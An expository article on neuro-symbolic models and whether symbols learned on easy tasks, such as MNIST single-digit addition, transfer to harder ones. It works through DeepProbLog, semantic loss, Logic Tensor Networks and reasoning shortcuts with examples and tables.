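# Symbolic knowledge and generalisation from easy training tasks to harder ones

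## The question and the argument for transfer

A neuro-symbolic model combines a neural network, which turns raw input such as an image into discrete values, with explicit rules that compute an answer from those values. The usual small example is MNIST addition, named after the collection that supplies its images of handwritten digits. The model trains on pairs of images labelled only with their sum, such as a handwritten 3 and a handwritten 5 labelled 8. After training, it has to add two three-digit numbers, each shown as a row of three images, although every training example had only one digit on either side. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019) used this task in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* to present a programming language that combines neural networks with logical rules. They claimed that the trained system extends to longer numbers "without additional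 training".

The general question is when a model trained only on easy cases can solve harder ones. This is difficult for a network without symbolic rules. With enough examples, such a network can learn to map two images of digits directly and accurately to one of the 19 possible sums, 0 to 18. But it has no output for a larger sum such as 412, and none of its training examples show what a digit in the hundreds place contributes. Networks that write out an answer digit by digit aren't limited to a fixed list of outputs, though they still have to learn place value from examples.

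### How the two parts fit together

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters. Training changes the parameters in small steps to reduce a loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. A classifier is a network that outputs a probability for each category, with the probabilities adding up to one. For a digit image, there are ten categories. In a neuro-symbolic model, the classifier is the perception network, which assigns each piece of input a probability for each symbol. A symbol is the discrete value that the network passes to the rules, such as the digit 7 as opposed to the pixels of a handwritten 7. Many papers use the term "concept" instead.

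A rule is an explicit statement about symbols. One rule is enough to add two single digits shown in images: the answer is N if the first image shows A, the second shows B, and N equals A + B. A person writes this rule, and training does not change it. The grounding is the link between images and symbols, and it is correct when each symbol has the meaning intended in the rules.

Weak supervision means training on the final answer only, with no labels for the symbols in between. It is attractive because labels for every intermediate symbol cost a great deal to collect, and it works because the rule limits what the symbols can be. Out of 100 possible pairs of digits, nine add up to 8. Only one pair adds up to 0 and only one to 18, so those two sums give the digits away completely. A pair that yields the given sum is an explanation of it, and a probabilistic model computes the probability of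 a sum by adding up the probabilities of all its explanations:

P(sum = s) = Σ P(first digit = a) × P(second digit = b), over all pairs with a + b = s.

Suppose the network gives the first image a probability of 0.6 of being a 3 and 0.4 of being an 8, gives the second image 0.5 for a 5 and 0.5 for a 6, and gives all other digits almost nothing. The sum is then 8 with probability 0.30, 9 with 0.30, 13 with 0.20 or 14 with 0.20. The label for this pair is 8. Training adjusts the network to make that label more probable, and since 3 + 5 is the only likely way to get 8, this raises the probability of a 3 for the first image and a 5 for the second. Repeated over thousands of pairs, this can produce a network that recognises single digits. KU Leuven's *DeepProbLog*, an overview by the language's developers, identifies this as the difference from the purely neural alternative, which can classify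 only sums.

The network does not have to change for the three-digit problem. It processes the six images one at a time, and a longer rule combines the six results.

This last step, and so the argument for transfer, works only for models that still apply the rules when they answer. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes four families of neuro-symbolic models. Probabilistic models like the one above apply the rules every time they produce an answer. Models that rely on a "semantic loss" apply them only in training, as a penalty on outputs that break the rules. Afterwards a network answers alone, so these models cannot be given a longer rule after training.

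### Ordinary accuracy and harder instances

The usual way to test a trained model is to give it new examples of the same kind as those it was trained on, such as new pairs of single-digit images after training on other pairs. A high score on this test is weak evidence of easy-to-hard transfer, which is good performance on instances harder than any in training, without further training. Colamonaco, Debot and Marra (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Object-Centric Learning with Distant Supervision*, used images of up to three handwritten digits, labelled only with their sum. Slot Attention, a purely neural method that divides an image into candidate objects, got 98.9% of the sums right on new images whose combinations of digits had occurred in training, but only 13.3% on combinations that had not.

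The meaning of "harder" varies between papers. *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021) trained recurrent networks, which apply the same block of computation repeatedly, on easy problems, then let them run for more steps on difficult ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) defined easy-to-hard generalisation as training on easy examples alone and testing on harder ones. Its chess experiments measured difficulty by each puzzle's Elo rating, which reflects how hard people find it. Models trained on the easy puzzles did well on easy puzzles but fell short on hard ones. *DART* (Tran, Phung and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition that does not depend on people, in which one instance is harder than another if its shortest solution is longer. By this definition, a larger maze is harder than a smaller one, and a Sudoku with half its cells blank is harder than one with 30% blank.

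Neither definition quite fits a model with a perception network, because a badly scrawled 7 makes a sum harder to get right without making the solution longer. Naming what grows or changes between training and test is more useful, and experiments in this field vary at least five things. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Neural-Symbolic Joint Training*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) vary the length of the numbers. Colamonaco and colleagues vary the number of objects in an image and the combinations in which they occur. In *Grounding vs. Compositionality*, Shahid and Rothe (2026) use picture puzzles to vary the depth of reasoning and the rules.

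| What changes | Training cases | Harder test cases | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Sums of three-digit numbers | Sums of numbers with 5 to 20 digits | Liu and colleagues |
| Number of objects | Images with up to three digits | Images with four or five digits | Colamonaco and colleagues |
| Depth of reasoning | Puzzles that yield to simple strategies | Puzzles that need long chains of deduction | Shahid and Rothe |
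| Combinations | Three quarters of all digit combinations | The remaining quarter | Colamonaco and colleagues |
| Task | Sudoku, where values in a row, column or box must differ | KenKen, which adds arithmetic conditions | Shahid and Rothe |

These changes test different parts of a model. If a long number is already cut into single images, the model only has to read more images of a familiar kind. With more objects in one picture, it must also find them and decide how many there are. A deeper puzzle may contain exactly as many symbols as an easy one and still take far more steps to solve. For new combinations, Shahid and Rothe give the formal condition that the basic parts must occur with the same frequencies in training and test, while no compound of those parts occurs in both. When the task changes, the network keeps its symbols and receives new rules for them, and the new task need not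 be larger.

### The four premises

Liu and colleagues' main argument for transfer is that the network only has to read single digits accurately, and the rules of addition do not depend on how long the numbers are. They also point out that no method can generalise beyond the kind of data it trained on without some assumption, because it does not see the test data during training. A neuro-symbolic model needs four assumptions.

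1. The symbols learned on easy cases mean what the rules take them to mean.
2. The parts of a hard case look like parts seen in training, and the network reads them accurately enough.
3. The rules hold at the larger size.
4. The reasoning finishes in the time available.

If all four are true, the model can solve hard cases without having seen one before. The network reads each part of a hard case correctly, so the rules start from the right symbols. The rules are true of the hard case, so applying them to those symbols gives the right answer once the computation finishes. The argument also gives a rough lower bound on the model's accuracy on hard cases, which is the share of those cases in which the network reads every part correctly. Accuracy can be a little higher because errors sometimes cancel. For example, a model that misreads 3 + 5 as 4 + 4 still answers 8.

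The meaning of the symbols is the least visible of these conditions because training does not check it. *Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers* (2024) calls a model symbol-correct when it maps each handwritten digit to the matching number, and stresses that the true symbols remain unknown throughout training. In the worked example above, training would have reinforced an initial leaning towards 2 and 6, since they also add up to 8. Other pairs may or may not correct the mistake. A wrong grounding that gives the right answer on every training example is a reasoning shortcut. Marconato and colleagues list the reuse of learned symbols in new tasks among the main benefits of neuro-symbolic models, provided the grounding is correct. Their example is a car that stops for red lights and for pedestrians. If its network confuses the two, the car still stops whenever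 it should. But if a new rule allows it to pass a red light in an emergency when nobody is on the road, it could mistake a pedestrian for a red light and fail to stop.

The premise is stronger than transfer requires. In another experiment, Manhaeve and colleagues trained networks on pictures of two coins labelled only "same" or "different". A system that consistently swaps heads and tails gets every label right, and would also do so with ten coins. The swap causes errors only when a new rule treats heads and tails differently, for example by counting the heads. So the grounding has to be correct in every respect the harder task depends on, which may be more than the easy task can teach.

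The premise about reading requires that the symbols in harder tasks look like those in training and that the system reads them accurately enough. The first condition holds by construction in MNIST addition, because the long numbers use digit images from the same collection as the short ones, but it can easily fail elsewhere. Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025), in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, added visual noise to digit images, too little to make them hard for a person to read, and the accuracy of their trained neuro-symbolic system dropped markedly. Longer numbers also require more accurate reading of each image, because six images offer three times as many chances of a misreading as two, and a single misreading usually makes the sum wrong.

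The rule in the training program only adds two digits. To handle three-digit numbers, a person has to extend the program with place value, the fact that a 3 in the middle position stands for thirty. The single-digit examples don't show this, so whatever the model gets right about tens and hundreds comes from the person who wrote the rules. Rules can also contain an unstated limit. Colamonaco and colleagues illustrate their method with a small program for images that contain at most two digits, each a 0 or a 1. It adds the values at two positions and counts an empty position as zero. Given an image with three 1s, that program could never return more than 2, however well the network read them. If the system has to learn its rules from short examples, there is even less reason to assume that they extend to longer ones.

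The time premise comes from the sum over explanations. Two single digits allow 100 combinations of symbols, two three-digit numbers allow a million, and every further digit on each number multiplies the total by 100. Checking them one by one soon becomes infeasible, and Marconato and colleagues note that exact computation of this kind is intractable in the worst case. But many problems have structure that a program can exploit. Addition, for instance, can be done column by column with a carry. Some models also save computation when they answer by taking only the most probable symbol for each image and applying the rules once. For addition this makes the time premise almost trivially true, but it discards the network's uncertainty about the symbols. It helps less with a puzzle like Sudoku, where finding the solution may take a long search even when every clue is certain.

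### Where opinion stands

Researchers in the field present transfer as a hypothesis with some supporting evidence. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) wrote up the discussions of a working group at a French workshop in October 2026. They call it a "research hypothesis" that explicit logical knowledge reduces what a network must learn, and so allows smaller models, less training data and better generalisation. They describe "encouraging results" in structured settings on data unlike the training data, and cite two. Neural Logic Machines, a 2019 architecture, generalised from small training instances to larger ones in sorting and graph reasoning. Liu and colleagues' system generalised from shorter to longer sums, and from fewer to more disks in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs.

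Both results are on tidy problems with exact rules. Liu's system also learns its rules instead of receiving them, so its success supports a more ambitious claim than the one in the opening example. Marra and colleagues want research to establish when such structure helps, and how much the benefit depends on whether the encoded knowledge is valid in the new setting. The two main challenges they name, a shared meaning for symbols and the computation that inference requires, match the premises about meaning and time. They reject the blanket claim that symbolic methods cannot scale.

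Shahid and Rothe are more critical, but of a simpler argument than the one above. They object to the assumption that a system that grounds its symbols correctly will automatically be able to reason about new combinations. Their comparison model recognised about 95% of the training digits and still failed on nearly all of the hardest puzzles. However, that model uses small trained networks to judge whether a condition holds, and it produces the whole solution in one step. The experiment is good evidence that accurate reading cannot make up for reasoning that stops too early, but we can learn little from it about a model whose rules are exact and run to completion.

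Stein and colleagues accept the use of symbolic rules but doubt the need for task-specific training. They would instead prompt a large pretrained model to read the symbols and have an ordinary program compute the answer. That would remove most of the risk that weak supervision teaches the wrong symbols, since the pretrained model has already learned how the word "seven" is used. It would not affect the premises about rules and time. In their comparison, which used models from around the start of 2025, the specially trained system still scored 11 percentage points higher on sums of five handwritten digits.

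## Addition rules supplied by hand

DeepProbLog is the best-known system in which a person writes the rules of addition and the network learns only to read digits. It extends ProbLog, an older logic programming language, with one construct that connects it to a neural network. A logic program is a list of facts and rules, and running it checks whether a statement follows from them. In ProbLog the facts have probabilities, so it computes the probability that the statement follows.

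Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019) explain the older language with a burglar alarm. An earthquake happens with probability 0.2 and a burglary with probability 0.1, and either one sets off the alarm. Mary hears a ringing alarm with probability 0.5, and calls if she hears it. Each combination of true and false facts is a possible world with its own probability. The probability that Mary calls is the sum of the probabilities of the worlds in which the rules imply a call. This is 0.14, because the alarm rings with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28 and Mary hears it with probability 0.5.

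### The neural predicate and the addition rule

A predicate is a statement with slots to fill in, such as digit(X, Y) for "image X shows the digit Y". In ordinary ProbLog, a person or a simple learning procedure sets the probability of each such statement. A neural predicate gets its probabilities from a network instead. MNIST addition needs one neural predicate and one rule. In simplified notation, they are:

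```
digit(Image, D)   has the probability that the network gives to D   (D from 0 to 9)
addition(Image1, Image2, S)   if   digit(Image1, D1)   and   digit(Image2, D2)   and   S = D1 + D2
```

The first line connects the predicate to the network, and the second is the rule for single digits. Both images go through the same network, so anything it learns from the left-hand image also applies to the right-hand one.

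To find the probability that the digits in two images add up to 8, the system first replaces the variables in the rule with concrete values and keeps only the combinations that produce an 8. This leaves nine pairs, none of which contains a 9. The network then classifies the two images and supplies the probabilities of the remaining digits. The system turns the nine alternatives into a logical formula and compiles it into a circuit of additions and multiplications, where multiplication stands for "and" and addition for "or". The circuit outputs the total probability of the nine pairs.

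The compilation is needed because probabilities can be added only when the alternatives exclude each other. Different pairs of digits exclude each other because each image shows only one digit, but an earthquake and a burglary can happen on the same night. Adding their probabilities, 0.2 and 0.1, would double-count the cases where both happen and give 0.30 instead of 0.28, so the compiler rearranges the formula to avoid the overlap.

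### One training step

Suppose the network gives image A a probability of 0.6 of being a 3 and 0.4 of being a 5. For image B it gives 0.3 to a 3 and 0.7 to a 5. The label for the pair is 8. Two explanations have a probability above zero, 3 + 5 and 5 + 3:

P(sum = 8) = 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.42 + 0.12 = 0.54.

The other 0.46 is the probability of sums that the label rules out, 3 + 3 = 6 and 5 + 5 = 10. The loss is the negative logarithm of 0.54, about 0.62, and it would be zero if the model were certain that the sum was 8. To reduce the loss, training has to raise the 0.54, which it can do only by changing the digit probabilities.

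The circuit shows which changes help. If the probability that A is a 3 goes up slightly, the probability of an 8 goes up 0.7 times as much, because B is a 5 with probability 0.7. For the probability that A is a 5, the factor is only 0.3. These factors are the derivatives of the sum's probability with respect to the network's outputs. The system calculates them alongside the probability itself: each point in the circuit holds a value and its derivatives, and combines them by the usual rules for differentiating sums and products. The chain rule then links the loss to any parameter θ inside the network:

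dL/dθ = dL/dP × Σ (dP/dpᵢ × dpᵢ/dθ), over all digit probabilities pᵢ.

Here dL/dP comes from the loss and equals −1/0.54. The circuit gives dP/dpᵢ, and backpropagation, the standard way of calculating derivatives inside a network, gives dpᵢ/dθ. The logical part doesn't use the network's internal parameters, and the network doesn't use the addition rules, so a programmer can replace either one without changing the other.

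The gradient pushes the network towards the digit probabilities that follow from knowing the sum is 8. Of the total of 0.54, 0.42 comes from 3 + 5, so given that sum, the probability that A is a 3 is 0.42 / 0.54, or about 0.78, up from 0.6. The probability that B is a 5 is also about 0.78, up from 0.7. The last layer of the classifier turns raw scores into probabilities, and the derivative of the loss with respect to A's raw score for 3 is 0.60 − 0.78 = −0.18. Ordinary supervised training would give the same derivative if a person had labelled image A "3 with probability 0.78, 5 with probability 0.22", so the rule in effect converts a label for the sum into an uncertain label for each digit.

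One step covers only a small part of the distance to 0.78, but the target rises as the network improves. If both images reached 0.78, the same label would imply a target of 0.92, and if they then reached 0.92, the target would be 0.99. A moderate preference therefore becomes near certainty over repeated steps.

If an untrained network gives every digit a probability of 0.1, it has no initial preference for training to build on. A label of 8 then only rules out a 9 in either image and leaves the digits 0 to 8 equally likely. The labels 0 and 18 determine both digits, but each occurs in only about one pair in a hundred.

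### Lists of digits

For longer numbers, the program has to turn a list of images into a number. Manhaeve and colleagues do this with a few short clauses and a new version of the addition rule. In the same simplified notation:

```
value(empty list, Total)  =  Total
value(list, Total)  =  value(rest of list, 10 × Total + D)   if   digit(first image, D)
addition(List1, List2, S)   if   S = value(List1, 0) + value(List2, 0)
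```

The program goes through the list from left to right with a running total that starts at 0. For each image it multiplies the total by ten and adds the digit. For images of a 3, an 8 and a 4, the total goes from 0 to 3, then 38, then 384. When the list is empty, the total is the result. The clause that handles one image calls itself for the rest of the list, so the program has no built-in limit on list length.

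The line that defines the network stays the same, and place value is entirely in the expression "10 × Total + D".

### The addition experiments

In the original 2018 experiment, the team at KU Leuven trained the model on sums of single digits and tested it on three-digit numbers. They published the result only as a curve of the test score during training. They said accuracy was somewhat lower than on single digits because errors on individual digits add up, and concluded that the model "generalizes well".

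For comparison, the team trained a convolutional network, a common type of image classifier that scans a picture for local patterns. It received the two images joined together and chose one of the 19 possible sums. Another version, which applied the same convolutional layers to each image separately, learned faster and reached a higher accuracy, though still below DeepProbLog's. The team wrote that the convolutional network "does not generalize to this variable-length problem setting". Its input was fixed at two images and its output at 19 sums, so it could not be run on the three-digit test.

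The 2019 extended version gives exact figures, but for an easier transfer test with two-digit numbers. Its baseline for single digits passes the two images through parallel convolutional layers and then chooses among the 19 possible sums. For two-digit numbers, a larger network of the same kind takes exactly four images and chooses among the 199 sums from 0 to 198. The table shows the percentage of sums each model got right on new images.

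| Trained on | Tested on | DeepProbLog | Network baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 single-digit sums | Single digits | 97.2 | 93.5 |
| 3,000 single-digit sums | Single digits | 92.2 | 78.3 |
| 300 single-digit sums | Single digits | 67.2 | 23.6 |
| 15,000 two-digit sums | Two digits | 95.2 | 60.9 |
| 1,500 two-digit sums | Two digits | 87.2 | 1.3 |
| 150 two-digit sums | Two digits | 72.7 | 0.8 |
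| 30,000 single-digit sums | Two digits | 93.4 | Could not run |

The last row shows the transfer result, in which a classifier trained only on single-digit sums got 93.4% of two-digit sums right, against 95.2% for one trained on two-digit sums directly. Each training set contained 60,000 images. Manhaeve and colleagues found no significant difference between the two results, so training on the harder task helped little.

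This is good evidence that a network can learn to recognise digits from labels for sums alone. It is weaker evidence for generalisation, because any equally good digit classifier would have scored about the same with this program, however it was trained. The result also depends on successful training, and training often went badly with little data. At 300 examples, DeepProbLog's accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points.

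In another experiment, the researchers replaced a share of the training labels with random numbers from 0 to 18. With 60% of the labels replaced, the baseline's accuracy on clean test sums fell to 52.7%, while DeepProbLog's was still 92.9%. The researchers then added a rule that the label is random with some unknown probability and otherwise follows the addition rule. This raised DeepProbLog's accuracy to 94.1%, and the model estimated the share of random labels at 0.618, close to the true 0.6. With 80% noise, the rule raised accuracy from 46.4% to 73.2%. A person can improve training this way by editing the program, without changing the network.

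In the other experiment the sum was also an image, so a training example consisted of pictures of a 3, a 5 and an 8 with no number attached. The network quickly learned to read every image as 0, because 0 + 0 = 0 satisfies the rule. To prevent this, the researchers added a term to the loss that penalises a network for using only a few of the ten digits. With a low weight on this term, the network still collapsed to zeros. With a medium weight it sometimes learned the right digits, and with the highest weight it did so consistently. The standard task avoids this particular collapse because its labels are numbers, and a network that reads every image as 0 cannot produce a sum of 8.

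### Whether the baseline was fair

The convolutional networks could not have competed on the transfer test however they were trained, because they, like any classifier with a fixed list of answers, were not designed for it. Manhaeve and colleagues explain in their introduction to neural networks that recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time, can take inputs of varying length, and they use one elsewhere in the paper for arithmetic problems written in words. A recurrent network that read the digit images in order and wrote the answer digit by digit could have attempted the three-digit test. It might have failed badly, but the experiment does not show how it would have done.

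The rows where both models trained and tested on the same length are more informative, because both had the same images and labels. Even there, the baseline had a serious handicap, because it treats the 199 possible sums as unrelated categories and has no information that 63 is one more than 62. There are on average about 75 examples of each sum in a training set of 15,000, and less than one in a set of 150. The baseline's 0.8% with 150 examples is no better than always answering 99, which is correct for about 1% of random pairs. DeepProbLog had only ten categories to learn, and even its smallest training set contained 600 digit images.

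The size of the gap also depends on who trains the baseline. In *Logic Tensor Networks*, Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020) retrained the same kind of network to compare it with their own system. With 30,000 single-digit sums it reached 96.0%, which cuts DeepProbLog's lead from almost four points to a little over one. With 15,000 two-digit sums it reached only 47.2%, nearly 14 points less than in the earlier experiment. These figures average the best 10 of 15 runs, so if anything they are too high. Differences in tuning could account for a lead of one to four points, but not for the much larger leads on two-digit numbers and small training sets.

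The comparison with the baseline fairly shows that the rule of addition helps a small network a lot when data is limited. But it was not a fair test of what networks without rules can do on longer inputs, because the team gave the network with rules the definition of addition and the decimal system, and gave the baseline an output that couldn't express the answer.

### Rules in the answer and rules in the loss

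Unlike DeepProbLog, many systems apply their rules only during training. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with another version of the burglar alarm that uses data from a camera and a seismic sensor. In the first design, three networks separately predict a burglary, an earthquake and an alarm. The loss goes up when their predictions conflict with the rule that the alarm rings exactly when there is a burglary or an earthquake, but the alarm network can still contradict the other two. In the second design, two networks predict the burglary and the earthquake, and the rule computes the alarm from their predictions, so the output always obeys the rule.

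The usual example of a rule as a training penalty is the semantic loss of Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*. It measures how likely the network's outputs are to satisfy a rule if we treat each output as an independent coin flip with the given probability. Up to a constant factor, it is

semantic loss = −log Σ (Π pᵢ × Π (1 − pⱼ)),

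where the sum goes over all combinations of true and false outputs that satisfy the rule, i over the outputs that are true in that combination, and j over those that are false. Suppose a network has three outputs with probabilities 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, and the rule is that exactly one of them must be true. The combinations that satisfy it have probabilities of 0.504, 0.054 and 0.014, which add up to 0.572, so the semantic loss is −log 0.572, or about 0.56. Training adds this number, multiplied by a chosen weight, to the ordinary loss.

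The sum inside the logarithm is the same kind of total that DeepProbLog computes over explanations, but here the trained network answers without it.

Such a penalty can be very useful when labels are scarce, because a network can learn from unlabelled images that each one belongs to exactly one class. With only 100 labelled digits and the rest of the MNIST training images unlabelled, Xu and colleagues raised a simple network's accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. When all the images were labelled, the penalty made no difference. The test images were of the same kind as the training images.

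The penalty also helped with rules that are much harder to satisfy. In one task, a network received a four-by-four grid with some connections removed and had to mark the connections on the shortest path between two points. On new grids, the penalty raised the share of answers that formed a valid path from 7.0% to 69.9%, and the share of exactly correct paths from 5.6% to 28.5%. Three in ten answers still broke the rule, even though the new grids were the same size as those in training. In another task, the network predicted how a person would rank four kinds of sushi, and the penalty raised the share of answers that were valid rankings from 2.7% to 55.3%.

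Derkinderen and colleagues compared building a rule into the model with adding it to the loss, on images of four-by-four Sudoku grids that the model had to classify as valid or invalid. With the rule in the model, average precision, a score that rewards ranking valid grids above invalid ones, was 99.7%. With the same rule in the loss it was 52.7%, the same as for a network without any rule and close to guessing. The comparison probably understates what a rule in the loss can do, because they added the losses together without adjusting the weight. They also present their experiments as a demonstration of their software, not as a final verdict. Even with the rule in the model, one variant that replaced probabilities with a form of fuzzy logic, in which statements can be partly true, scored only 50%.

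A penalty has no effect on longer inputs when the network outputs the final answer itself. For example, a network that picks one of 19 sums can be trained with a penalty for contradicting the digits. The penalty adjusts the existing weights so that the 19 outputs agree better with addition, but it cannot create an output for 412. Even if that output existed, a penalty applied only to sums up to 18 would not specify what it should do. The grid network has the same problem. It has one output for each connection in a four-by-four grid, which has 16 points and 24 connections. A five-by-five grid has 40 connections, so 16 of the outputs it needs do not exist. Applying the rule afterwards, by choosing the most probable valid path, would repair broken paths on small grids but would not produce the missing outputs.

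Some networks without built-in rules can take inputs of any length, but they face a different obstacle. The penalty applied only to short training examples, and nothing checks the network's longer answers against the rule. Those answers may still obey it, but only if the network has learned the rule in a form that extends to longer inputs.

The situation changes if the penalised network outputs symbols, as in Logic Tensor Networks, developed by Badreddine and colleagues. For MNIST addition, the system states the rule as a formula: for every training pair with sum n, there exist digits d1 and d2 with d1 + d2 = n such that the first image shows d1 and the second shows d2. Fuzzy logic gives the formula a degree of truth between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the digit classifier to maximise this degree.

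To evaluate "there exist", the system takes a kind of average over all pairs of digits with the right sum, and the resulting degree of truth is not a probability. In the worked example above, a plain average over the nine pairs that make 8 gives 0.54 / 9 = 0.06, which is a poor measure of whether such a pair exists. A generalised average with a higher exponent weights the best pair more heavily, and an exponent of 6 gives about 0.29. But Badreddine and colleagues found that using a high exponent from the start led to poor results, because it reinforces whatever the untrained network favours. They got the best results by raising the exponent gradually from 1 to 6, though about one run in five still got stuck at the beginning.

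The formula serves only as a training objective. Accuracy is measured by classifying each image with the trained classifier and checking whether the digits give the correct sum. Logic Tensor Networks got 98.0% of single-digit sums right after training on 30,000 examples, and 95.4% of two-digit sums after training on 15,000. DeepProbLog's figures for the same tasks are 97.2% and 95.2%. Both methods produce a network that classifies one digit at a time, and whether the rule was in the loss or in the model makes little difference to that network.

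Such a classifier can also handle longer numbers if it is attached to the list program above, and the combined system would answer in the same way as DeepProbLog. Transfer therefore depends less on where the rule was during training than on whether the network outputs symbols for pieces of a fixed size and whether a rule combines them when the system answers.

| Model | What the network outputs | How it gets the answer | With longer numbers |
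|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | A digit for each image | The rule in the program | Extend the rule and keep the network |
| Logic Tensor Networks | A digit for each image | Adding up the digits after reading them | Extend the addition step and keep the network |
| Classifier of sums with a rule penalty | One of 19 sums | The network alone | No output for sums above 18 |

Recent software makes it easy to switch between these designs. Manhaeve, Colamonaco and colleagues (2026), in *DeepLog*, object that researchers often treat the choice between putting knowledge in the loss and putting it in the model as a fundamental divide. In their library, that choice is one of several settings. One of their examples adds a semantic loss to an ordinary classifier with two lines of code in the training loop.

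Badreddine and colleagues mention that their system allows a trained predicate to be reused on new data. On MNIST addition, however, they both trained and tested on two-digit sums, so the 95.4% is not a transfer result. DeepProbLog's 93.4% remains the direct measurement of transfer, for one extra digit on each number.

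## When easy examples do not fix what the symbols mean

DeepProbLog could go from one-digit to two-digit sums because its network had learned to read each digit correctly. The individual digits had no labels, but training on the sums was enough because only one reading of the ten digits agrees with all the sums. If the training set lacks some combinations of digits, several readings may agree with every training label, and the labels then don't favour the correct one.

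### Definition and count

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a case where a model makes the training labels as probable as any model of its kind could, but its symbols don't match the true ones. An ordinary mistake, such as reading some 7s as 1s, makes some training sums wrong, so further training can correct it. A model with a reasoning shortcut gets every training sum right, so the loss is already at its minimum and further training doesn't correct the symbols. Testing the final answers on new examples of the same kind doesn't reveal the problem either.

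Their theorem counts the groundings that fit a training set. Write a grounding as a function α from the true symbol to the symbol that the network outputs, so that α(3) = 5 means the network reads every 3 as a 5. Write the rule as a function β from symbols to the answer, which for MNIST addition is the sum. The count is

number of groundings that fit = Σ 1[β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in training], over all functions α.

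The bracket is one if the condition holds and zero otherwise. The correct grounding always satisfies the condition, so the count is at least one, and any other grounding counted is a shortcut. The count depends on which combinations appear in the training set, not on how often they appear. Ten thousand more images of a pair already in the set do not change it, while a new pair adds a condition, which can lower the count but never raise it.

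The theorem assumes that the symbols determine the answer and that each image shows one definite set of symbols, which rules out a scrawl that could be a 1 or a 7. It doesn't refer to any particular training method. Marconato and colleagues show that the same shortcuts also affect systems that use the rule only as a training penalty, because a wrong reading of the symbols that satisfies the rule isn't penalised.

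### Five digits and four sums

A small version of MNIST addition, MNIST-Half, makes the count easy to do by hand. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts*, use only the digits 0 to 4 and train on four sums:

0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5, 2 + 4 = 6.

The same network reads both images and chooses among the five digits. The first sum forces it to read a 0 as 0, and the second forces it to read a 1 as 1. The other two require α(2) + α(3) = 5 and α(2) + α(4) = 6, so how it reads a 2 determines how it reads a 3 and a 4. It can't read a 2 as 0 or 1, because it would then have to read a 4 as 6 or 5, which aren't among the five digits. This leaves three groundings, in which it reads a 2 as 2, 3 or 4.

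| Grounding | Reads 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 as | 2 + 3 | 2 + 4 | Unseen: 3 + 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Shortcut A | 0, 1, 3, 2, 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Shortcut B | 0, 1, 4, 1, 2 | 5 | 6 | 3 |

All three groundings get every training sum right. On 3 + 4, which is not a training sum, the correct grounding gives 7, shortcut A gives 2 + 3 = 5 and shortcut B gives 1 + 2 = 3.

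Counting both orders, there are 25 pairs of these digits, of which 7 occur in training. Each shortcut gets only one of the other 18 right, 1 + 1, so a model that has adopted a shortcut should score about 6% on unseen pairs. DeepProbLog scored 6% on them, although it got 98% right on new images of the training combinations. It read 43% of digits correctly in the training combinations and 39% in the others, as we should expect from a network that reads every 0 and 1 correctly and every 2, 3 and 4 wrongly.

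The five runs of each system differed by only about a percentage point, so none of them can have found the correct grounding. The same is true of Logic Tensor Networks and of a system trained with the semantic loss. If training picked one of the three groundings at random, about five of the fifteen runs would have found the correct one. The theorem counts the groundings that fit, but it doesn't predict which one a network will find.

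The fault is easy to repair in this case. Both shortcuts fail on every unseen pair except 1 + 1, so adding any other unseen pair to the training set would rule them both out.

Longer numbers may not expose the problem. Suppose we attach the trained network to the program for lists of digits and ask for 202 + 314. The columns pair a 2 with a 3, a 0 with a 1 and a 2 with a 4, all of which occurred in training. Shortcut A reads the numbers as 303 + 213 and shortcut B as 404 + 112. Both give the correct answer, 516, because the wrong readings cancel within each column. They would still cancel with a thousand such columns. If we change one digit to get 203 + 314, the last column pairs a 3 with a 4. The right answer is 517, but the shortcuts give 515 and 513.

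### A longer test that cannot reveal the fault

A test of length generalisation can miss a shortcut. The constructed example below starts from a real two-image task in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024). Each image shows a 0 or a 1, and the label is 1 when the two differ. A model that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 still gets every label right, as with the pictures of coins.

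The rule can be extended to sequences of any length, with the answer "odd" if the sequence contains an odd number of 1s and "even" otherwise. Every training sequence has two images. Two of the four possible groundings map both digits to the same symbol, so they give the wrong answer, "even", for a 0 followed by a 1. The correct grounding and the swapped one both fit the training data.

The swapped network, which reads each 0 as a 1 and each 1 as a 0, counts n − k 1s in a sequence of n images that contains k 1s. If n is even, k and n − k are either both odd or both even, so the network is right about whether the number of 1s is odd or even. If n is odd, only one of them is odd, so the network is always wrong. For the sequence 0, 1, 1, 1, it counts one 1 instead of three and correctly answers "odd". For 0, 1, 1, it counts one instead of two and answers "odd" when it should answer "even".

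| Length of test sequences | Correct grounding | Swapped grounding |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (as in training) | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 100% | 0% |
| 21 | 100% | 0% |

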